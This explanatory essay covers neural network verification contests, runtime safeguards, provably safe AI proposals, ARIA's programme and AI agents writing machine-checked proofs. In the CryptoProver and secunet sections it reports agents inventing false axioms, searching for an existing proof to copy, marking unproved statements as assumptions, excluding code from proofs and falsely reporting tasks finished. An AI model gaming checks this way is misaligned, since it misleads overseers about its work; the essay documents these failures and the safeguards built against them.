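The neural network verification contest VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, runs every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. A verifier has to prove that a property holds or produce an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and the 2026 contest had thirteen. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

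The largest network was VGG16, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters that recognises objects in photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture, within time limits that averaged 20 minutes. On a network of 3.6 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 177 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, and a typical proof took 20 to 40 seconds. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGG16.

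Language models are hard to verify because of their design as well as their size. They use transformers, whose calculations are harder to bound. The competition included two small transformers for CIFAR-10 with at most 76,000 parameters. Their proposers had cut the number of layers to make proof feasible, and the networks were only about 60% accurate. α,β-CROWN still completed only 123 of 200 proofs.

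The problem set closest to a real product involved networks that read German road signs. The best network was 96.45% accurate. Nobody proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. Another set tested small networks that filter messages to chatbots, for example by recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The property was that the network gives the same answer for every list in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, 662 of them by finding counterexamples. Many lists in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of those failures may never affect a user. A proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

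Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 3,108 problems. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months, with the AI system Claude writing the code. It competed against tools that had been in development for years, and its result suggests that verifiers are becoming faster and easier to build.

Most verifiers have not been proved correct themselves, so they are part of the trusted base. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the cases in which a standard attack succeeds, so it is hard to tell from the results whether ACT is better or mistaken. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks mathematical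 proofs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) instead proves the verifier itself correct. Its CIFAR-10 network reached only 57.7% accuracy, about 30 points below the best networks with a similar kind of guarantee.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Proof has worked best on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first calculated the best advice for every situation and stored it in a table. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its heading. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the five outputs: clear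 of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

Here engineers could write rules about the real task. They chose ten, including one that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. This rule covers a region of possible encounters, while a robustness proof covers only inputs close to one test picture. Because the network has five inputs instead of 3,072, a verifier can also divide the region into pieces and check them all.

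The proofs quickly became faster. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compares times for this rule on two of the networks. Reluplex, the 2017 verifier, took 231 and 366 seconds, while its successor Marabou took 40 and 54. Some of the original proofs for other rules had taken days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of rule and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

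Of the 186 answers, 47 were counterexamples. Finding these before a flight lets engineers retrain a network or use the table again in situations the network gets wrong.

Proving a rule about one piece of advice also does not prove that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because the network gives new advice as they move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combined the networks with a model of the aircraft's motion and proved that a whole encounter stays safe. The proof covered two simplified systems because some of the real ones were not public.

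In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring the 45-network version, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). The main alternative was the original table, which gives the right advice by construction and whose only drawback is the memory it uses. So even in the best case for neural-network proof, the only benefit that could justify the proof was a saving of 2 gigabytes.

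Collins Aerospace gave the competition a similar task, using networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. Some properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are measurements of a machine, and engineers already know some of the rules that apply to them.

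### Guarding a network instead of proving it

A runtime safeguard removes the need to prove the network correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex. An unproved main controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, normally operates the system. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch transfers control to a simpler fallback controller before the danger becomes unavoidable. In Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

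Suppose a delivery robot travels at no more than 20 metres per second and can always brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot can travel 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake whenever the gap is 42 metres or less. If the gap is larger, the robot will still have at least 40 metres at the next check, whatever the network does in between. The same argument applies at every check, as in the proof for the factorial program, and it does not depend on how the network works.

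The proof assumes that the obstacle stands still, that the brakes work and that the robot knows how far away the obstacle is. On a real street, another neural network may supply that distance. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor will guard only against collisions with the obstacles it did detect.

The safeguard reduces performance whenever the fallback takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that designers deliberately make the fallback less capable so that they can analyse it. Cautious assumptions make it take over more often. If the robot's makers can guarantee only half the braking force on wet roads, the stopping distance doubles to 80 metres, and the robot will drive slowly through streets where the network would have driven normally.

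In the traditional design, the fallback also keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the network when the danger has passed and retrain it on its mistakes. They tried this on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, and describe the result as safe "without unduly sacrificing performance".

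The benefit of handing control back to the network depends on how long the fallback would otherwise run. Suppose, for illustration, that the network does work worth $100 an hour and the fallback does work worth $40. If the fallback runs 2% of the time, the average is $98.80 an hour. If the first alarm comes halfway through the shift and the fallback runs until the end, the average is $70. A well-designed safeguard can therefore lose much less value than certified training, which lowers the network's accuracy on every input, including harmless ones.

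Designers do not always have to prove the fallback safe in advance either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the fallback's plans while the system runs. Their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but still flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions. This approach lets a maker use a more capable fallback, but it requires more computing on board.

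### Patients and road miles

Makers of unverified products offer evidence of how well a product does its whole job. Regulators clear medical AI devices on clinical evidence, and the public judges driverless taxis largely by their accidents. If a program finds 900 of 1,000 known cases of pneumonia, a hospital can be 95% confident that it will find between about 88% and 92% of similar cases, which is close to what the hospital wants to know. A robustness proof would show that a slight change in brightness cannot alter the program's answer on certain images. If certified training lowered accuracy by nine points, as on CIFAR-10, the program would miss 90 more of every 1,000 patients with pneumonia. The loss may be smaller on X-rays, but the maker would have to show that in a trial.

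Statistical testing requires many trials when failures are rare. If a product works n times in a row without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A nuclear protection system therefore needs about 3,000 successful tests in a row to show that it meets the standard in Rushby's example, which is less than one failure in a thousand demands. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a taxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Analysts can get an answer sooner by counting more common events, such as crashes that injure someone, but they must then assume that fewer injuries also mean fewer deaths.

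Updates make this worse, because a maker that retrains its network cannot assume that results from earlier test miles or patients still apply. It must also rerun its proofs, but rechecking the ACAS Xu rules takes minutes. For a product that changes every month, a fast proof of a few rules may be the only strong evidence that stays current.

Statistical evidence also depends on future cases resembling past ones, which attackers work to prevent. Spam and malware filters face such attackers every day, while chest X-ray programs seldom do. The competition included networks that classify malware, and α,β-CROWN settled all 150 of those problems, proving robustness in 121. Malware detection is a promising market for proof, but the proofs cover only changes up to ε, and attackers can make larger ones.

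When a network or its inputs are too large for exact proof, two of the 2026 competition tools, NNV and n2v, can instead sample the network's behaviour and give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Unlike exact proof, this guarantee assumes that the samples are typical.

A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for a proof in addition to trials when the rule is short, the inputs are few and a single failure would be disastrous, as with collision-avoidance advice or the maximum dose from an insulin pump. For image recognition, a buyer who does not expect attackers should usually choose the more accurate network and rely on test statistics. Some researchers have proposed avoiding the choice between proof and accuracy by having networks write ordinary programs, which can be formally verified.

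## Proposals for provably safe AI tools and the doubt that they could compete, 2023–2025

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that people use neural networks to learn how to do a task but not to perform it. An AI system would turn what the network had learned into an ordinary program with a proof, and people would run only that program. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, were mainly worried about future AI systems that nobody could control. They also had nearer-term products in mind, such as a computer that provably lets nobody in without valid credentials.

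Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the program to perform worse than the network it came from. Neural networks learn well because training can change their numbers in tiny steps that reduce errors, which nobody can do with lines of code. After training, a network is one way of carrying out a calculation, and they think an ordinary program can do it as efficiently. They cite research in which older methods beat neural networks at estimating values between known points when there are few variables. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, performs a task of this sort, and its developers had a working table before anyone trained networks to imitate it. But Tegmark and Omohundro give no example of a program that reads images as well as the network it came from, and they concede that an AI system might need human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code.

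They accepted that the change could be expensive. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, and they asked whether human survival might be worth $1 trillion of it, or $50 trillion. They proposed that the law require makers of powerful hardware to build machines that run only code with a proof of compliance. Verified products would then have no unverified rivals, so their success would not depend on customers preferring proof. American regulators similarly keep a drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe.

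Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, doubted that programs could replace neural networks in general. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users, and favours verified software wherever it does the job. But Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to stay ahead at the things it does best, so programs are "uncompetitive" as a complete substitute. The disagreement is over how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, conjectured that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can write as code. Cats can't write down any of what they know this way, people can write down a modest part, and a very capable AI system might manage most of it.

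### What AI could prove in 2025

Tegmark calls it *vericoding* when a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, collected 12,504 specifications and tried vericoding with ordinary language models.

In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers, given as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the answer to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. If the lowest digit comes first, the list 1, 1 has the value 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, so adding the list 1 must give a list with the value 4, such as 0, 0, 1. The specification contains nothing about carrying. The model has to find a method and prove that it works for lists of any length.

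Software first screened each answer for known ways of cheating, such as a Lean command that leaves a gap in the proof. The proof checker then accepted the answer or sent back error messages, and the model could try again. For most tasks, models had five attempts.

| Language | Tasks that passed quality checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus proof tool | 2,166 | 44% |
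| Lean | 6,368 | 27% |

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver handles the routine steps of a proof, while in Lean the model has to do more of them. Almost two-thirds of the Lean tasks also came from a collection that was not used for Dafny or Verus, and some of those tasks require several functions that work together. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, so a few of the successes may be meaningless.

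If AI had proved 82% of the code in the base case for free and experts had proved the rest at the usual price, the cost of verification, F, would have fallen from $4 million to $720,000, or $720 for each of the 1,000 buyers. At Lean's rate of 27%, each buyer would still have paid $2,920. The real savings would have been smaller, because the functions a model fails to prove tend to be the expensive ones, and most of the benchmark's tasks cover a single function instead of a whole product.

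These rates went out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By April 2026, AI agents had written and verified an entire compression library, lean-zip, in Lean, the language with the lowest rate. Tests have also moved closer to real maintenance work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs the vericoding benchmark with one in which models complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project.

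Even a perfect score would not settle the argument between Tegmark and Hatfield-Dodds, because every task starts from a specification, and someone would first have to turn what a network has learned about X-rays into a specification.

### Adding a model of the world

A correct program can still do harm if it controls a machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed combining three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

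The delivery robot that brakes 42 metres from an obstacle has simple versions of all three. Its world model contains the braking force and the assumption that obstacles stand still. The specification is that the robot never hits an obstacle, and the proof is the argument about stopping distance. The neural network that steers the robot does not need to be verified.

Errors in the world model add up over time. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system that is provably safe for n steps according to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The robot's monitor takes ten steps a second. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of safety is 94% over one minute but only 2.7% over an hour. The robot would probably do far better, since most errors in the model would not cause a crash,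 but its maker could not promise that. To promise 99.9% for an hour, the maker would need an ε of about one in 36 million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again.

Proponents of provably safe AI tools argue that these could remain competitive, mainly because the cost of proof can be spread over many products. Rigorous tests cost money for every new AI system, which tempts developers to skip some. Specifications and proof methods can be reused, so each new system should cost less to verify. Intel found this with its arithmetic circuits, whose specification hardly changed from one chip to the next. The seL4 team did not always find it, because a small change to the kernel could require a lot of new proof.

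Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that it matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by pointing out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs and their uncertainty explicit. This is a good answer for the robot, since an engineer can measure its brakes. It is weaker for another of their examples, an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, because its world model would have to describe the human body, which is much harder to check.

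### ARIA looks for customers

Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 proposal, directed it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training a provably safe system "wouldn't be economically competitive", and that customers would choose mainstream AI anyway. To answer the second claim, a team would train a provably safe controller for a complex system and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without safety proofs. To answer the third, an organisation would put a provably safe system into use.

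The programme looked for narrow industrial uses, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, asked for problems that scientists already understood and companies already handled more slowly or at greater cost, and for fields where unreliability was keeping AI out. These conditions suited a verified product, because buyers had a reason to pay for reliability and ARIA could compare the result with existing practice.

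The call left out verified software, on the grounds that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Two years later, ARIA made verified software the programme's main application.

| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | A shared language and platform | Larger, with £18 million from the machine-learning budget |
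| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop AI for the tools | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects, then over £8 million for two to four teams | Second phase dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

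ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives another reason for dropping the second phase of applications. The plan had assumed that companies might keep risky, powerful AI off the open market, but they had not done so. Pilot teams could still finish their work. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and was working with industrial partners.

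Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann took over. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges an international agreement to use only guarded AI to be less likely than before. Dalrymple had calculated that countries and companies might accept such an agreement if guarded AI offered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and the restrictions ended within 15 years. Without an agreement, guarded AI has to compete with unrestricted AI for customers, and a product with only 5% of its rival's value could not survive.

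By November 2026 ARIA was inviting teams, on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product had been a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet. The programme ends in late 2027.

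ARIA never ran its planned test of whether a provably safe controller could outperform unproved ones and find a user. It changed course because AI was advancing quickly, and the decision is weak evidence about whether the controllers would have worked.

### Why there are so few examples

Critics of these proposals argue that if such safety proofs were remotely practical, examples would be easy to find. People would pay a great deal for a drone that provably cannot hurt anyone, or a driverless car that provably cannot crash, whether or not they worried about advanced AI. Companies have spent years and large sums developing drones and driverless cars, but none comes with such a proof.

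This argument is flawed because a missing product shows only that nobody expected it to be profitable. The break-even condition can fail because F is high, there are few buyers, or the benefit goes to someone else. Before 2026, the critics could have made the same argument about compression software, even though lean-zip's main theorem was already provable.

Some moving machines, such as the trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, already come with proofs, though these assume that the sensors and brakes work. Researchers have also proved collision avoidance safe in simplified models. In these cases engineers could describe the machine with a few measurable quantities. As critics point out, nobody yet has a comparable description of a city street or a human body, and making proofs easier to produce will not provide one.

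How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesis machine safe depends on what exactly must be proved. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not know what much of human genetic material does. Defenders of the proposals reply that the critics have picked the hardest version. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A programmer could write a check that compares each order with a fixed list and prove that it refuses every match. This would be an ordinary proof about a program, and it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

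### Provable products that may not sell

Buyers of the modest version of the DNA machine have little reason to pay for the proof. Suppose a pandemic would cost the world $1 trillion, and the proof lowers its probability by one in ten million for each machine. The proof then prevents an average loss of $100,000 per machine. If the laboratory that buys the machine would bear a millionth of the damage, its own benefit is ten cents. A legal requirement like the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed could give laboratories a reason to pay for the proof, but better mathematics will not.

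This also weakens the critics' point about missing examples, which assumes that the people who would benefit from a proof also decide whether to buy it. A power company choosing a firewall has more reason to buy a proof than the laboratory does, because it would pay for some of the damage from an attack. But it still needs a reason to believe the proof. Ammann notes that a buyer must be able to tell that a proof belongs to the product it has received rather than to another version. A buyer with the right skills could rebuild software from the proved source, but somebody would have to inspect the parts of a physical machine.

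By contrast, hospitals would gladly buy an X-ray program that provably recognised pneumonia, but there is no specification to prove it against. Without one, cheaper proofs or a law requiring proofs would not help its maker.

### Arriving second

A verified product can also fail because it comes out late. Suppose one company does some testing on a new product and releases it after a year, while another company verifies the same kind of product and needs two years, partly because it can't use ready-made components that have no proofs. During the second year, customers get used to the first product, other companies build things that connect to it, and its maker fixes the worst faults. Customers then expect the verified product to behave the same way, even where that behaviour is hard to make secure. The second company's investors have also waited twice as long for any income.

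The delay raises each remaining buyer's share of the cost of the proof. If 3% of the 1,000 buyers in the base case commit to the first product each month, 640 remain after a year. Each must then pay $6,250 instead of $4,000 towards the $4 million proof, for a benefit still worth $5,000.

AI could shrink this disadvantage even if it helps both companies equally. If both worked ten times as fast, the careful company would still take twice as long, but it would be only about five weeks behind. It would lose 36 buyers instead of 360, and the proof would cost each remaining buyer about $4,150. If F also fell to $720,000, the proof would cost each remaining buyer $1,125 even after a full year's delay.

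Past verified products give this argument mixed support. Digital's VAX kernel came too late for its market. But Inmos finished the proved version of its floating-point unit before the conventional one, and browser makers adopted verified cryptography long after the unverified kind had become standard. Being late matters much less for a part that fits into an existing product than for a new kind of product. Tegmark's own team is working on an existing product, verifying the messaging app Signal.

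## AI systems write the proofs and the cost falls, 2025–2026

For most software, a proof as expensive as seL4's costs more than the bugs it prevents. In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, and that language models would write the proofs without expert help within a few years. By November 2026, AI agents had proved properties of 123 open-source libraries and of the code that encrypts Signal messages.

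### A strict checker for an unreliable writer

Kleppmann's main argument was that a wrong proof does little harm if a checker will reject it. If a model finds a valid proof once in 20 attempts, at $5 an attempt, a valid proof costs about $100 on average, and nobody has to read the failures. A program that read X-rays correctly once in 20 attempts would be useless, because no checker could pick out the right answer.

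He also expected AI to increase demand for proof, since he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. People would still need to write the specification, but that takes far less time than writing a proof by hand. He suspected the last obstacle would be cultural, because engineers would have to realise that the methods had become practical.

Models still needed a lot of help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Anthropic's coding agent completing many complex proof steps by itself, with an expert acting as its "project manager". Even in the spring of 2026, models had made little progress on simple benchmarks. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* uses the same 20 small tasks to compare how often models can write a program that passes tests and how often they can prove a finished program correct. For models released up to April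 2026, the success rate for proofs was 75 to 95 percentage points lower in one family of models and 85 to 95 points lower in the other.

Yet ten agents had finished lean-zip by that April. The difference probably lies in how the models worked. In the benchmark, each model had one try at each task and used the checker's error messages to make corrections. An agent working on a real library can search for facts already proved, split a hard theorem into smaller ones, and keep going for hours.

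### CryptoProver and its audit

Signal uses the curve25519-dalek library for the 255-bit arithmetic behind its secret keys. A three-person team proved the library correct in what it described as five months of focused work. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) then removed the human-written proofs and had an AI system, CryptoProver, write new ones.

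People gave CryptoProver a contract for each public function, stating what the function must return, and a library of definitions and arithmetic facts. The library included 48 *axioms*, which are statements that the checker accepts without proof. People also chose the order in which to tackle the modules. The agent had to write all the intermediate statements and proofs connecting the library to the contracts. For a function that adds two large numbers, for example, it might need to state and prove that the result equals the remainder when the true sum is divided by a fixed prime.

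The agent, running Claude Fable 5, finished in 11.4 hours and used $466.99 of computing. Its proof passed all 2,031 checks on a fresh installation of the checker, with no new axioms and no changes to the working code. The proof was less than half as long as the human one. More than half of its 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the human version, so the agent had not simply reproduced it from memory.

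At the base case's $800 a day, three people working full-time for five months cost about $220,000, or roughly 470 times CryptoProver's bill. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the five months are calendar time rather than hours worked, and the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared the contracts, the library and the plan. In a second test, Sun and colleagues wrote a formal version of the published standard for the ChaCha20 cipher, and the agent then proved an existing implementation correct in 15 minutes for $4.14. The specification almost certainly cost more than the proof, since an expert's hour costs $100 at the base-case rate.

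The history of CryptoProver also shows a weakness in Kleppmann's argument. An early version had the easier job of filling 1,178 gaps in the human proof, and reported that it had dealt with 97.1% of the whole library. The work took 52 hours and cost $1,452. Sun and colleagues then audited the result by hand and found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of the axioms were false, including one that amounted to the claim that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others.

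The checker worked correctly, since it is supposed to accept axioms. Sun and colleagues had told the agent not to add any, but only in its written instructions. The agent broke both of the rules that relied on instructions alone. It kept to the rule against changing the specification, which a separate program enforced, in all 451 rounds of work. The later version has eight automatic checks, one for each way of faking success that Sun and colleagues had identified.

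The agent had been able to do the work without inventing axioms. Every invented axiom that was traced came from a long session in which the agent was rereading its own growing output. In a fresh session, the same model found and proved correct versions of all 11 statements for $45.

Running Fable 5 on the full task without CryptoProver's tools and checks produced a worse result at a higher price. The run cost $1,117 and ended with a report that the task was finished, but seven errors remained. The model also tried 38 times to search the project's history, which might have contained the original proof. A proof checker therefore makes an unreliable model usable only if the model cannot change what it has to prove or copy an existing proof, and building those safeguards costs money. Sun and colleagues also tuned their safeguards on curve25519-dalek itself, so verifying the next library may cost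 more.

### Defects that passed 49,280 checks

At the German security company secunet, agents wrote both the programs and the proofs, using SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of 77,700 lines that includes ciphers, software for private networks and a secure chat program. Agents wrote all the code except one small module, which a person had written. A supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

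Philipp estimates that the agents reduced human time by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a version of FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method that should resist quantum computers. The agents' version took about six hours of supervision, a factor of 40. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Computing for FrodoKEM and two other modules cost €150 in total. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and an experienced developer would presumably have narrowed the gap.

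These cheaper proofs guarantee less than CryptoProver's. For a few ciphers and similar components, they show that the code computes the right result. For the rest, including FrodoKEM, they mostly rule out run-time errors such as overflow or reading past the end of a list.

Two of the defects that got through show the kind of error these proofs can miss. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right only for the smallest. Nothing overflowed, so every proof succeeded, but official test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both machines must combine the same four items in the same order to derive their keys. The agent swapped two of them, and every proof still succeeded. When the team connected the program to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the opening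 exchange worked because it does not use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

Any competitor would run these tests. Intel and Airbus replaced some of their tests with proofs, but Philipp's team could not have done so here, because nobody had specified the properties that the tests checked.

Here too, when the agent could not prove some statements about another key-exchange method, it marked them as assumptions and falsely reported that it had finished. After Philipp's team forbade this, the agent began excluding pieces of code from the proof. Some exclusions are legitimate, so the team could not ban them automatically and relied on human review. The supervisor therefore has to check for these shortcuts as well as guide the agent, which will make the supervisor's hours hard to reduce further.

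### Proofs about programs people already use

Secunet's software would have to win customers from established programs. Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of 123 libraries that already had users.

They also avoided writing a new specification for each library by using the *harnesses* from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open-source libraries. A harness is a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library and checks for a crash. Fuzzing runs the harness on millions of different strings, but Claude had to prove that it would finish normally for every string shorter than 64 megabytes. Some harnesses also check other properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and the proof then covers those too.

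EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 harnesses. Sources disagree on the proofs' total length. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) gives a billion lines, while Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both give 180 million. The smaller figure fits better with *Pre-QED* (2026), which puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. At that length, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, whereas a billion lines would require more than four million per harness.

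Nobody needs to read these lines, but people need to examine the trusted base, which includes the harnesses, the proof checker, and mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program. *Pre-QED* also questions whether fuzzing harnesses suit this purpose, since they were written to provoke crashes. The proof covers only the calls that a harness makes, so a browser that calls the same library in a different order gets no guarantee.

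Claude worked on the compiled machine code, so the proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct. The program's original language also no longer matters once the program is compiled. This helps with older languages that may lack the mathematical definition a proof needs, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives COBOL, still in wide use, as an example. However, a proof about RISC-V code does not apply to the version of the library that runs on an ordinary PC. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have started on that problem. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and servers and are harder to model than RISC-V processors.

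OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These fixes make the libraries safer for everyone who uses them, including people who never ask for a proof, which makes the proofs harder to sell.

Google DeepMind applied a similar method to Signal in November 2026 with a system called AlphaProof Code. Experts decided what to prove, and agents wrote Lean proofs about the compiled code. The project took five people four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) relays DeepMind's statements that such work had previously taken expert teams years and that people had to check only about 1% of the code. Sources again differ on the proof's length. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines, and *Google DeepMind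 Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million. The two counts may cover different parts of the work.

The Signal proof covers selected security guarantees of the encryption, which is a stronger specification than the absence of crashes. But it applies to a test program for messages between two people, not to all of Signal's library. To check whether the method would catch real mistakes, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and DeepMind chose both bugs itself.

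### Old and new costs

The table converts expert time into money at $800 a day. Its first proof, for a company called Category, is about a transaction fee rule and appears again below.

| Work | Without AI | With AI | Missing from the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category's fee rule | 4 person-weeks, $16,000 | Under $800, expected | Computing, and any actual attempt |
| FrodoKEM, code and proof | 6 weeks, $24,000 | 6 hours, $600 | Computing, plus the review and preparation that double the time |
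| curve25519-dalek, proof only | 3 people for 5 months, up to $220,000 | $467 | Contracts, trusted library, planning, and an earlier run at $1,452 |
| Signal's messaging core | Years, according to DeepMind | 5 people for 4 weeks, $80,000 | Computing, and building AlphaProof Code |
| 239 harnesses from 123 libraries | – | About $90,000 of computing, a rough estimate | Staff, failed attempts, and the models of the processor and Linux |

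The last estimate, about $730 a library, assumes ten tokens (word fragments) per line of proof and the price of $50 per million tokens that The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* gives for Claude Fable 5.1. The true cost could be several times higher, because agents also use tokens for reasoning and for proofs that fail, or lower if scripts generated much of the text. At the same price, The Next Web estimates that Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem cost $300,000. A first attempt at that proof failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together.

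None of the new figures includes maintenance, which was hard to predict for seL4. Sun and colleagues say a pressing open question is whether anyone can maintain the generated proofs as a library changes. Philipp found secunet's code reviewable but untidy, and it repeated the same FrodoKEM logic for each size.

However, upkeep may work differently when proofs are this cheap. People had to repair seL4's internal rules by hand, but CryptoProver's agent writes such rules itself. If the contracts stay the same, a maker could replace the old proof with a newly generated one for a few hundred dollars. Even at one release a week, that would cost about $24,000 a year for a library like curve25519-dalek. A new feature would still need a new contract, which a person would have to check.

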